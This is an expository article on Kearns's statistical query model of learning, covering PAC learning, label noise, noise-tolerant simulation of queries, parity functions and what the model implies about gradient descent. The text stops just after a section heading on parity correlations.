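# The statistical query model of learning and what it says about gradient descent

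## Learning from random examples, label noise and gradients

In the statistical query model, a mathematical model of machine learning, an algorithm can only request the average of a function over the data, and each answer may be slightly off. It never sees individual data points. The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced the model in 1993 and published the full version, *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, in 1998. He wanted a general way to build learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels in their data.

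Theorists have since also used the statistical query model to prove outright that, for some problems, any algorithm of this kind needs an extremely large number of queries. The gradients that train neural networks are also averages over data, so many researchers interpret these theorems as limits on gradient descent. Whether they are right depends on details of the training, such as how many examples are used for each gradient and how finely the computer rounds it.

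### Valiant's model of learning

Suppose every input $x$ is a string of $n$ bits. A *target function* $f$ gives each input a label, 0 or 1. Inputs turn up at random, according to a probability distribution $D$ that the learning algorithm does not know, and an *example* is a pair $(x, f(x))$. After some number of examples the algorithm outputs a *hypothesis* $h$, which is its own rule for labelling inputs. The *error* of $h$ is the chance that it gets a fresh input wrong:

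$$\text{error}(h) = \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

The examples are drawn from the same distribution used to measure the error, so an input too rare to appear among the examples also adds little to the error.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, built a definition of "learnable" on this picture. In the form that Kearns uses, a class of functions is efficiently learnable if one algorithm works for every target $f$ in the class, every distribution $D$, and every choice of two small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. "Works" means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm outputs a hypothesis with error at most $\varepsilon$. "Efficiently" means that its running time is at most a polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the length of the shortest description of $f$. For $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million of them, while one that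 takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. (Valiant's own version was a little different. The algorithm got only positive examples, plus an oracle that would classify any input on request, and the hypothesis could never answer yes where the truth was no.)

This is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explain it with a customs official learning to spot smugglers. The official searches everybody for a while, then settles on a rule. If the rule should be right about at least 80% of travellers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the official's superiors want to be 98% sure that one training period will produce such a rule, $\delta$ is 0.02.

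How many travellers must the official search? Say there are $K$ candidate rules, one of them correct, and the official picks any rule that fits every case so far. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding this up over all $K$ rules gives a total below $\delta$ as soon as

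$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

With a thousand candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rules $K$, so a class of $2^n$ functions needs a number of examples proportional to $n$.

A learner therefore needs relatively few examples, but finding a rule that fits them can take a lot of computation. Valiant argued that some easily computed functions must be infeasible to learn, because an algorithm that learned them could break good ciphers. His argument assumes that good ciphers exist, which nobody has proved.

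### How quickly an average settles

Take any yes-or-no property of an example, such as "the first bit is 1 and the label is 0", and let $p$ be its true probability. The obvious estimate of $p$ is the fraction of $m$ random examples that have the property. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance that this estimate $\hat p$ misses by $\tau$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \tau\,\big] \le 2e^{-2m\tau^2}.$$

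It also covers the average of any function with values between 0 and 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\tau^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so $m = \ln 40 / 0.0002$, or about 18,400 examples. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many, about 73,800, because $m$ is proportional to $1/\tau^2$. The error of an average over $m$ examples therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. These guarantees hold for any $p$ and any distribution, so they tend to overestimate the number of examples needed. For a fair coin and an error of 0.01, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 9,600 tosses, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 18,400.

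The same sample can be used for many estimates. To get a million probabilities right to within 0.01, all at once and with 95% confidence, it is enough to divide $\delta$ by a million, which raises $m$ only to about 87,500. However, the choice of properties must not depend on the sample, a condition that matters a good deal for gradient descent. Someone who looks at the data first and then picks a property that happens to be common in it will get a misleading estimate.

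### Wrong labels

Real data contain mistakes. Angluin and Laird modelled the simplest kind, which they called classification noise. The inputs are correct, but each label is independently flipped with probability $\eta$. The *noise rate* $\eta$ is below 1/2, since at 1/2 the labels carry no information about $f$. The goal is still to find a hypothesis close to the true $f$.

The customs official's method now fails. One wrong label can be enough to leave no rule in the class that fits all the examples. A natural repair is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. A rule with true error $d$ disagrees with a noisy example either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong, so its rate of disagreement is

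$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)d.$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$, so it has the lowest rate of disagreement. With $\eta = 0.1$ it disagrees with 10% of the examples, and a rule with error 0.2 disagrees with 26%. Noise shrinks the gap between the two by the factor $1-2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.45$ the gap is a tenth of its noise-free size, and measuring it takes a hundred times as many examples because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the square of the gap. This growth is polynomial in $1/(1-2\eta)$, so Angluin and Laird let the running time of a noise-tolerant algorithm grow polynomially with that quantity.

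So noise below 1/2 does not destroy the information, but the search for the rule is again difficult. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for simple rules of the form "$x_1$ and $x_4$ and $x_7$ are all 1", so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Angluin and Laird noted that this rules out only the approach of minimising disagreements directly.

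Angluin and Laird avoided this problem for one important class, the k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most $k$ bits or negated bits, and it is true when every clause is. Valiant's method for clean data keeps every possible clause that all the positive examples satisfy. A single negative example wrongly labeled positive can make that method discard a clause that belongs in the formula. For each possible clause, their procedure instead measures what fraction of the examples that violate it are labeled positive. If the clause belongs in the formula, all these examples are really negative, and the fraction is close to $\eta$. If including the clause would cause substantial error, many of these examples are really positive, and the fraction is clearly higher. There are at most $(2n+1)^k$ clauses, so for a fixed $k$ testing them all takes polynomial time.

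This works because a k-CNF formula can be split into a manageable number of parts, each of which can be tested separately. Other classes can't be split in the same way, and before 1993 each one needed its own method. Kearns could cite only "isolated instances" of efficient noise-tolerant algorithms after Angluin and Laird's, and no general way to convert an algorithm for noise-free data into a noise-tolerant one. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) also recall only a few such algorithms from that period in *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model*. Kearns's solution was to require every algorithm to use the data only through approximate averages, as the k-CNF procedure already did.

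### Parity functions

One class of functions resisted this treatment, and it runs through the whole subject. A *parity function* has a hidden subset of the $n$ input bits. Its label is 1 if the number of ones among the hidden bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. If $c_i$ is 1 when bit $i$ belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$f(x) = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_nx_n \pmod 2.$$

"Modulo 2" means that only the remainder after division by 2 counts, so $1 + 1 = 0$. There are $2^n$ parity functions on $n$ bits.

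With clean labels, a parity function is easy to learn because each example is a linear equation in the unknowns $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in roughly $n^3$ steps by adding them together so that unknowns cancel, then substituting back. Here are four examples on four bits, for the hidden subset {1, 3, 4}. The last column repeats the equations with the label of example A wrong.

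| Example | Input | Equation, clean labels | Equation, A's label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | $c_1 + c_2 = 1$ | $c_1 + c_2 = 0$ |
| B | 0110 | $c_2 + c_3 = 1$ | $c_2 + c_3 = 1$ |
| C | 0011 | $c_3 + c_4 = 0$ | $c_3 + c_4 = 0$ |
| D | 1101 | $c_1 + c_2 + c_4 = 0$ | $c_1 + c_2 + c_4 = 0$ |

With clean labels, adding A to D cancels $c_1$ and $c_2$ and leaves $c_4 = 1$. Then C gives $c_3 = 1$, B gives $c_2 = 0$, and A gives $c_1 = 1$. These values recover the hidden subset {1, 3, 4}.

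The same steps with A's label wrong give $c_4 = 0$, $c_3 = 0$, $c_2 = 1$ and $c_1 = 1$, which is the subset {1, 2}. This hypothesis fits all four examples, but if every input is equally likely, it predicts no better than a coin toss, because two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A fifth example can reveal that there is an error. Input 1010 has the true label 0, but its bits are the sum of A and B, whose labels now add up to 1. At least one of the labels for A, B and the new example must be wrong, but we can't tell which from these equations.

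Elimination does badly here because it adds labels together, and errors pile up in the sums. In the example, $c_2$ comes out as the sum of all four labels. Blum and colleagues give the general rule: the sum of $s$ noisy labels is correct with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\eta)^s.$$

At $\eta = 1/4$, a sum of four labels is correct about 53% of the time, and a sum of thirty beats a coin toss by less than one in two billion. With a hundred input bits, elimination routinely adds up more than thirty labels.

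Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parity functions of $n$ bits from noisy labels. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes the problem as widely conjectured to be hard even when the noise rate is as low as about $1/\sqrt n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is about one wrong label in a hundred.

### Loss, gradient and gradient descent

Neural networks do not learn by solving equations. A network is a formula with $N$ adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which together make up a list $\theta$. For an input $x$ it computes an output $g_\theta(x)$. A *loss* function $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the label $y$. A common choice is the squared loss, $\tfrac12(g_\theta(x) - y)^2$. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.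 *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves every parameter a little way against its entry in the gradient:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \gamma \cdot \text{gradient},$$

where the *learning rate* $\gamma$ sets the size of the move. Take a model with a single parameter, $g_\theta(x) = \theta x$, and the example $x = 2$, $y = 3$. At $\theta = 0$ the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is $(\theta x - y)\,x = -6$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the step takes $\theta$ to 0.6, and the loss falls to 1.62.

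That was one example. Training uses an average over many, and everything later depends on which average.

The *population loss* is the average of the loss over the whole distribution of examples, and its gradient is the *population gradient*:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(g_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Gradient descent on the population loss is mostly a theoretical tool. Researchers can compute the population gradient exactly for a toy problem, such as a four-bit parity, by averaging over all 16 inputs. For photographs or text, they have only samples from the distribution, not the distribution itself.

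*Full-batch gradient descent* averages the gradient over the same $m$ examples at every step. After the first step, the parameters depend on those examples, and so does the function being averaged. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a function chosen independently of the sample, so it no longer guarantees that the sample's gradient is close to the population gradient.

*Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent*, or mini-batch SGD, draws $b$ fresh examples for every step and uses their average gradient. With $b = 1$ it is single-example SGD. Because the examples are fresh, the mini-batch gradient equals the population gradient on average, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each entry at each step. If the entries for single examples lie between −1 and 1, a batch of 128 puts a given entry within 0.24 of its population value with 95% confidence. Getting within 0.01 would take about 73,800 examples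 per step, four times the earlier count because the range is 2 instead of 1. Engineers who train networks usually shuffle a finite data set and go through it several times, which is somewhere between the mini-batch and full-batch definitions.

Whether training uses fresh or reused examples affects what a network can learn. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), the theorems depend on how finely the computer rounds the gradient relative to the batch size $b$ for mini-batch SGD, and relative to the sample size $m$ for full-batch descent.

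## Kearns's STAT oracle and its tolerance (1993–1998)

Kearns placed an intermediary called STAT between the learning algorithm and its data, so that the algorithm could use the data only through approximate averages. STAT is an *oracle*, which in computer science is a component that answers one fixed kind of question by a method left unspecified.

### Queries and answers

A *statistical query* is a pair $(\chi, \tau)$. The function $\chi$ takes an input $x$ and its label $y$ and gives 1 or 0, so it expresses a yes-or-no property such as "the first bit is 1 and the label is 0". The number $\tau$ is the *tolerance*, the largest error that the algorithm will accept in the answer. (Kearns wrote it $\alpha$ and called it the allowed approximation error.) The exact answer would be

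$$P_\chi = \Pr_{x\sim D}[\chi(x, f(x)) = 1],$$

and STAT may return any number between $P_\chi - \tau$ and $P_\chi + \tau$.

Later authors also allow real-valued query functions and ask for their average value. The values lie between −1 and 1 in Feldman's *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (2016), and between 0 and 1 in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). Switching between the two ranges only rescales the tolerance by a factor of two. STAT($\tau$) denotes an oracle that answers every query to within $\tau$.

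The oracle may return any number within the tolerance of the true value, so its errors need not be random or average out to zero. Within these limits, an opponent who knows the target function and wants the algorithm to fail may choose the answers. An algorithm counts as a statistical query learner only if it succeeds against every such opponent.

*Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries* (Aslam and Decatur, 1994) describes a simple algorithm that copes with worst-case answers. It learns a conjunction, an "and" of some of the $n$ input bits, by finding which bits appear in it. For each bit $i$, it asks for the probability that bit $i$ is 0 while the label is 1, with tolerance $\varepsilon/2n$, and keeps the bit if the answer is at most $\varepsilon/2n$. If the bit belongs to the conjunction, the true probability is 0, so the algorithm always keeps it. If the true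 probability is above $\varepsilon/n$, every permitted answer is above $\varepsilon/2n$, so the algorithm drops the bit. If the true probability is in between, the algorithm may wrongly keep the bit, but this adds at most $\varepsilon/n$ to the error. There are at most $n$ such bits, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon$.

Repeating a query to Kearns's oracle does not help, because the oracle can give the same wrong answer each time. In 2005, Ke Yang defined a gentler "honest" oracle, which draws a fresh sample for each query and returns the query's average over that sample (Reyzin, 2020, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*). Its errors are random, so an algorithm can shrink them by repeating the query and averaging the answers. A learner built for Kearns's oracle also works with the honest one if the samples are large enough, but a learner built for the honest oracle may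 not work with Kearns's.

### Conditions for efficiency

Without further limits, the model would be too powerful. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and numbered, and a query has the value $2^{-i}$ on the $i$-th input if its label is 1, and the value 0 otherwise. The binary digits of the exact answer then give the label of every input, so a single query with tolerance zero reveals the whole target function. Kearns points out that without limits on computing time or tolerance, learning from statistical queries is equivalent to learning from examples.

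Kearns therefore calls a class of functions efficiently learnable from statistical queries only if some algorithm can learn every target in the class, under every distribution and for every $\varepsilon$, in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the length of the target's shortest description. For every query, $1/\tau$ and the time it takes to compute $\chi$ on one example must also be at most polynomial in these quantities.

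The last two conditions make it practical to answer the queries from data, by drawing a sample, computing $\chi$ on each example and reporting the average. With $n = 100$ and a tolerance of $2^{-50}$, the sample would need roughly $2^{100}$ examples, or about $10^{30}$. A $\chi$ that takes $2^n$ steps to compute would be just as impractical, because every example would require that many steps.

This definition has no counterpart to Valiant's failure probability $\delta$. In Valiant's model, $\delta$ accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, which is unnecessary here because STAT's answers are always within the tolerance. A randomized algorithm could still sometimes fail, but all of Kearns's algorithms are deterministic. The analysis needs $\delta$ again when a real sample replaces the oracle.

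### What a tolerance costs

By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample size needed to answer a query within tolerance $\tau$ is proportional to $1/\tau^2$, so the tolerance represents a sample size. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly ten thousand examples for each answer, and a tolerance of 0.001 to roughly a million. Feldman calls $1/\tau^2$ the *estimation complexity* of a query algorithm.

An algorithm with many queries does not need a new sample for each. Kearns's first theorem covers an algorithm whose queries all come from a finite family $Q$, with no tolerance smaller than $\tau$. One sample of size

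$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2}\log\frac{|Q|}{\delta}\right)$$

is then enough to answer everything the algorithm asks, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof is the argument by which one sample settled a million probabilities at once: divide $\delta$ among all the members of $Q$.

The relevant count is the number of queries the algorithm *could* ask, which can be far larger than the number it does ask. An algorithm may choose its second query after seeing the first answer, so Hoeffding's inequality alone does not cover that query. However, if the sample is accurate for every query in $Q$ at the same time, it is accurate for whichever ones the algorithm picks.

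Suppose an algorithm works on 100 bits and may ask, for any conjunction of bits and negated bits, how often the conjunction holds and the label is 1. There are $3^{100}$ conjunctions, since each bit can appear plain, negated or not at all. A single sample of about 568,000 examples is enough to estimate all these frequencies to within $\tau = 0.01$, with failure probability at most $\delta = 0.05$. Drawing a fresh sample for every query takes about 300,000 examples in total for ten queries, but more than four million for a hundred. Fresh samples therefore need fewer examples only when the algorithm asks few queries.

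When the query class $Q$ is infinite, Kearns replaces $\log|Q|$ with the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of $Q$, which is the size of the largest set of points that the functions in $Q$ can label in every possible way.

These guarantees can require many examples. In the conjunction learner above, with $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tolerance is 0.0005, and answering the hundred queries takes about 16.6 million examples by Hoeffding's inequality. An algorithm that sees the examples and picks a conjunction that fits them all needs 723, by the formula for $K$ candidate rules with $K = 2^{100}$.

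Aslam and Decatur traced much of this waste to the way Kearns measures error. The learner only has to tell a probability of 0 from one above 0.001, but the oracle must be accurate to 0.0005 even when the true probability is 1/2, which takes the most examples to estimate. They proposed queries with *relative* error, where the answer must be right to within, say, half of the true value, and the oracle may decline to give a number when the true value is below a threshold. The number of examples the conjunction learner needs then grows like $n/\varepsilon$ instead of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. They also proved that exactly the same classes are efficiently learnable with either kind of error. The later VSTAT oracle saves examples in a similar way, with a tolerance that narrows for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

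### Why the number of queries matters too

Even when one sample can answer a huge family of queries, the number of queries matters as well as the tolerance, because the simulation has to compute $\chi$ on the whole sample for each query. A limit on either quantity also implies little about the other. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015), in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, remark that a lower bound on the number of examples does not give a lower bound on the estimation complexity, because a query algorithm can make up for coarse answers with many queries.

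Kearns tried to carry a known lower bound over from Valiant's model, in which learning a class of VC dimension $v$ to error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $v/\varepsilon$ examples in the worst case. An algorithm that makes $r$ queries of tolerance $\tau$ can run on about $r/\tau^2$ examples, so $r/\tau^2$ must be at least on the order of $v/\varepsilon$. This bound is almost useless, because it allows either a single query of tolerance $\sqrt{\varepsilon/v}$ or $v/\varepsilon$ queries of tolerance 1. Kearns called the second case "ludicrous", because with tolerance 1 the oracle may return any number between 0 and 1.

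He then proved that for every class of VC dimension $v$ there is a distribution under which a learner needs on the order of $v/\log v$ queries, each with tolerance at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The distribution uses $v$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One has probability $1-2\varepsilon$, and the learner may know its label in advance. The other $v-1$ share the remaining $2\varepsilon$ equally, and their labels are random.

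Because of the heavy input, the true probability for any query is either at most $2\varepsilon$ or at least $1-2\varepsilon$, whatever the other labels are. If the tolerance is $2\varepsilon$ or more, the opponent can always reply with one of those two numbers and reveal nothing about the other labels. With a finer tolerance, the answer can reveal something, but even an exact answer tells the learner only how many of the light inputs match a certain pattern. This count has at most $v$ possible values, so it gives at most $\log_2 v$ bits, and the learner needs a number of bits proportional to $v$ to label the light inputs well.

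This bound applies to every class, but some classes require far more queries. Parity functions on $n$ bits have a VC dimension of only $n$, yet Kearns showed that no polynomial number of queries with permitted tolerances can learn them.

### Answering queries from noisy labels

In return for these restrictions on the learner, Kearns got tolerance of wrong labels. When each label is flipped with probability $\eta$ below 1/2, the average of $\chi$ over the noisy data differs from $P_\chi$ in a predictable way, so one can correct for it.

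Take any query $\chi$ with values 0 and 1, and sort the inputs into two groups. For some inputs the label makes a difference to the query, meaning that $\chi(x,0) \ne \chi(x,1)$. Let $p_1$ be the probability of drawing such a label-sensitive input, and $P_1$ the chance that the query is true for one of them. For all other inputs $\chi$ has the same value whichever label arrives. Let $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ be their probability and $P_2$ the chance that the query is true for one of them. The number that the learner wants is

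$$P_\chi = p_1P_1 + p_2P_2.$$

Noise has no effect on the label-insensitive inputs, and they still contribute $p_2P_2$. On a label-sensitive input, a flipped label turns a true query false and a false one true. The query therefore comes out true either because it really is true and the label is intact, or because it is really false and the label is wrong, with total probability

$$(1-\eta)P_1 + \eta(1-P_1) = \eta + (1-2\eta)P_1.$$

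The rate at which a rule disagrees with noisy examples had the same form. That was the special case where the query is "the rule and the label differ", and every input is label-sensitive. In general, the probability that the query is true on a noisy example is

$$P_{\text{noisy}} = p_1\big[\eta + (1-2\eta)P_1\big] + p_2P_2.$$

Solving for $p_1P_1$ and adding $p_2P_2$ back gives

$$P_\chi = \frac{P_{\text{noisy}} - \eta p_1 - p_2P_2}{1-2\eta} + p_2P_2.$$

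Everything on the right except $\eta$ can be estimated from noisy examples. The estimate of $P_{\text{noisy}}$ is the average of $\chi$ over them. The estimate of $p_1$ is the fraction of inputs for which $\chi(x,0)$ and $\chi(x,1)$ differ, which can be computed without the labels. The estimate of $p_2P_2$ is the fraction of inputs that are insensitive and have $\chi = 1$, which wrong labels don't affect.

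Let the query be "the first bit is 1 and the label is 1", with the first bit equal to 1 in half of all inputs, a true value of 0.10 and a noise rate of 0.2. The label matters only when the first bit is 1, so $p_1 = 0.5$, and $P_2 = 0$ because the query is false for all other inputs. Out of 1,000 examples, 500 have first bit 1, of which 100 truly have label 1 and 400 have label 0. Noise turns 20 of the 100 into 0s and 80 of the 400 into 1s. That leaves $80 + 80 = 160$ examples for which the query appears true, a noisy value of 0.16. The formula gives

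$$\frac{0.16 - 0.2\times 0.5 - 0}{1 - 0.4} = \frac{0.06}{0.6} = 0.10.$$

Aslam and Decatur later found a shorter version. Let $\bar\chi$ be the query with the label reversed, here "the first bit is 1 and the label is 0". Then

$$P_\chi = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy}}[\chi] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy}}[\bar\chi]}{1-2\eta}.$$

In the example, the noisy average of $\bar\chi$ is 0.34, and $(0.8\times0.16 - 0.2\times0.34)/0.6$ is again 0.10. The formula doesn't require sorting the inputs, and it also holds for queries with values other than 0 and 1.

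Dividing by $1-2\eta$ magnifies any sampling error. If the sample gives 0.17 instead of 0.16, the corrected answer is about 0.117 instead of 0.1, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.017. Errors in $p_1$ and $p_2P_2$ add to this, but the total stays below 2.5 times that size. To keep the final answer within $\tau$, the simulation therefore has to estimate each quantity to within a constant times $\tau(1-2\eta)$. This increases the sample size by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, or about 2.8 at $\eta = 0.2$, the same factor as for comparing rules by their disagreements with noisy data.

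### When the noise rate is unknown

The formula requires $\eta$, but a learner usually knows only an upper bound $\eta_b$ on it. A wrong guess causes a large error. In the example, assuming a noise rate of 0.1 gives 0.1375, and assuming 0.25 gives 0.07.

Kearns's solution is to try a grid of closely spaced values between 0 and 1/2, running the whole learning algorithm once for each. At least one value is close to the true noise rate, and that run produces a good hypothesis. The learner then draws more noisy examples and picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest of them. Angluin and Laird had shown that minimising disagreements over all conjunctions is NP-complete, but here the learner only has to check a short list of hypotheses.

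Together these steps prove Kearns's main theorem. Any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with noisy labels, at any noise rate below 1/2. For a finite query family the number of examples is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}\log\frac{|Q|}{\delta} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta\tau(1-2\eta_b)}\right).$$

The first term is the number of examples needed to answer the same queries on clean data, multiplied by $1/(1-2\eta_b)^2$. The second is the number needed to choose among the hypotheses. The proof also works for any fixed input distribution, which matters because many learning algorithms need a particular one, such as the uniform distribution.

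The number of repeated runs in Kearns's proof grows like $1/\big(\tau(1-2\eta_b)^2\big)$. Aslam and Decatur reduced it to the order of $\frac1\tau\log\frac{1}{1-2\eta_b}$ by spacing the guesses of the noise rate widely at low rates and tightly near 1/2. At $\eta_b = 0.45$, ignoring constants, this reduces the noise-dependent factor from 100 to 2.3.

### Other kinds of noise

The derivation assumes the same noise rate $\eta$ for all inputs. Kearns could relax this by letting the rate change over time, as with a machine that works perfectly except for occasional bursts of errors. An adversary may choose the sequence of rates in advance, provided their average stays below a bound under 1/2. The learner shuffles the examples before using them, which spreads out the bursts so that they look almost like ordinary noise.

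Noise rates that vary by input are harder to handle, because the factor $1-2\eta$ no longer comes out of the average. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020), in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*, proved that Kearns's conversion still works if each example comes with its own probability of a wrong label and these probabilities are not too close to 1/2 on average. Learners rarely have that information. The paper cites Chen and co-authors (2020), who showed that when the rates are known only to be bounded below 1/2, statistical query algorithms can need more than polynomial resources to get arbitrarily close to the best possible error.

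Statistical query algorithms have limited protection against an adversary who replaces whole examples, inputs included, which takes almost no extra work to get. If the adversary corrupts a fraction $\tau/2$ of the data, the average of a yes-or-no query moves by at most $\tau/2$. An algorithm that works with any error up to $\tau$ will therefore still work, as long as the sampling error is at most $\tau/2$. Scott Decatur proved a result of this kind in 1993, in which the tolerable rate of corruption is proportional to the algorithm's tolerance.

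### Learning a conjunction with few relevant bits

To use the theorem, one has to rewrite an existing algorithm so that it uses only statistical queries. Kearns's most detailed example is again a conjunction of bits, but only $k$ of the $n$ bits matter, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. The simple learner above needs a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2n$, so its sample grows like $n^2$. David Haussler had shown in 1988 that with clean labels the number of examples need only grow like $\log n$.

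Haussler's algorithm first discards every bit that is 0 in some positive example, because such a bit can't be part of the conjunction. It then builds a hypothesis greedily, each time adding the remaining bit that rules out the most negative examples. Noise breaks the first step just as it breaks Valiant's method for k-CNF formulas.

Kearns's version replaces both steps with queries.

1. One query estimates how often the label is 1, with tolerance on the order of $\varepsilon$. If that is rarer than $\varepsilon$, the hypothesis "always 0" is already good enough. Otherwise $n$ more queries estimate, for each bit, the probability that the bit is 0 and the label is 1. Dividing by the first answer gives the chance that the bit is 0 in a positive example, and the algorithm keeps the bits for which this is close to 0. The tolerance here is on the order of $\varepsilon^2/r$, where $r$ is the number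 of bits that the second step will add.
2. The algorithm starts with an empty conjunction, which accepts everything. For each remaining bit it asks in what fraction of the wrongly accepted inputs that bit is 0, because adding the bit would reject exactly those. The $k$ true bits together reject all wrongly accepted inputs, so at least one of them rejects a $1/k$ share. A tolerance on the order of $1/k$ for these fractions is therefore enough to find a useful bit. The algorithm adds it and repeats the step.

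If each added bit rejects at least a $1/(2k)$ share of what is left, the share remaining after $r$ rounds is at most $(1-\frac{1}{2k})^r$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds. With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 22 rounds are enough, and the whole algorithm makes at most $1 + 1{,}000 + 22\times1{,}000 = 23{,}001$ queries.

The queries within a step can share a sample, so the sample size depends on $n$ only through $\log n$. Doubling the number of bits to 2,000 makes the sample about 7% larger. The second step needs a fresh sample for every round because its queries depend on the bits already added. That step needs a number of examples proportional to $k^3$, compared with $k$ for Haussler's algorithm, and the first step's sample size has a factor of $1/\varepsilon^4$. Kearns did not know whether these sample sizes could be improved.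 But by his theorem, the algorithm tolerates any noise rate below 1/2 with no further analysis.

### Which algorithms fitted

Kearns examined the learning algorithms known at the time and found that nearly all of them could work from statistical queries, some without any change. The table shows the main examples and whether each class already had an efficient noise-tolerant algorithm.

| Class of functions | Distribution of inputs | Noise-tolerant algorithm before Kearns |
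|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | any | yes |
| Conjunctions with few relevant bits, sample size logarithmic in $n$ | any | no |
| Decision lists (chains of if–then rules) | any | yes |
| Unions of axis-aligned rectangles in the plane | any | no |
| Axis-aligned rectangles in $n$ dimensions | any | no |
| Formulas that use each variable once | independent bits | yes |
| Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size | uniform | no |
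| Half-spaces through the origin (perceptrons) | same in every direction | no |

The algorithm for constant-depth circuits takes slightly more than polynomial time, $n^{\text{poly}(\log n)}$, with or without noise. The algorithm for rectangles in $n$ dimensions also needs unlabeled inputs from $D$. The main theorem allows this because a learner with noisy examples can ignore the labels.

A perceptron through the origin labels a point 1 if it lies on one side of a plane, and the learner must find the direction $u$ perpendicular to that plane. For any trial direction $w$, the learner can use one query to estimate how often the half-space of $w$ disagrees with the labels. If the distribution looks the same in every direction, this probability equals the angle between $u$ and $w$ divided by 180 degrees, so a disagreement of 0.25 means an angle of 45 degrees. The learner can determine $u$ closely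 enough by measuring its angles to $n$ independent directions, using a tolerance on the order of $\varepsilon/n$ for each query.

Later work added many more methods to the list, including most standard approaches to convex optimisation (minimising bowl-shaped functions). In 2016 Feldman could name only one kind of problem, solving linear equations over a finite field, that was known to be much easier for ordinary algorithms than for query algorithms. Learning parity functions from clean labels is a problem of this kind.

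## Why parity functions cannot be learned from statistical queries (1993–2005)

Kearns proved that a learner restricted to statistical queries needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with $n$ to learn a parity function on $n$ bits. Blum's lecture slides *Characterizing SQ-learnability* (2022) give a shorter version of the proof. In this version, the oracle gives the same answer to a query whichever parity is the target, and that answer is within the tolerance for almost all parities.

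The proof assumes that every input is equally likely. Kearns's definition requires a learner to succeed under every distribution, so failing under this one is enough to show that parity functions cannot be learned. The result holds even if the learner knows the distribution in advance.

### Splitting a query in two

It helps to write the labels as $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd, instead of 0 and 1. The parity function for a hidden set $S$ of bits is then

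$$f_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i\in S} x_i}.$$

Let $\chi(x,y)$ be any query with values between −1 and 1. Since $y$ has only two possible values, every such query has the form

$$\chi(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x),$$

where $a(x) = \tfrac12[\chi(x,1)+\chi(x,-1)]$ and $b(x) = \tfrac12[\chi(x,1)-\chi(x,-1)]$. Setting $y$ to 1 and then to −1 confirms this. If the target is $f_S$, the exact answer to the query is

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi(x,f_S(x))] = \mathbb{E}[a(x)] + \mathbb{E}[b(x)f_S(x)].$$

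The term $\mathbb{E}[a]$ does not involve the label, so it is the same for every target. The query's expected value therefore depends on $S$ only through $\mathbb{E}[b f_S]$, the *correlation* of $b$ with $f_S$. For two functions with values ±1, the correlation is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree.

One example is the query that equals 1 if the first bit is 1 and the label is odd, and 0 otherwise. For this query, $a(x) = x_1/2$ and $b(x) = -x_1/2$, so $\mathbb{E}[a] = 1/4$.

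### Different parities are uncorrelated

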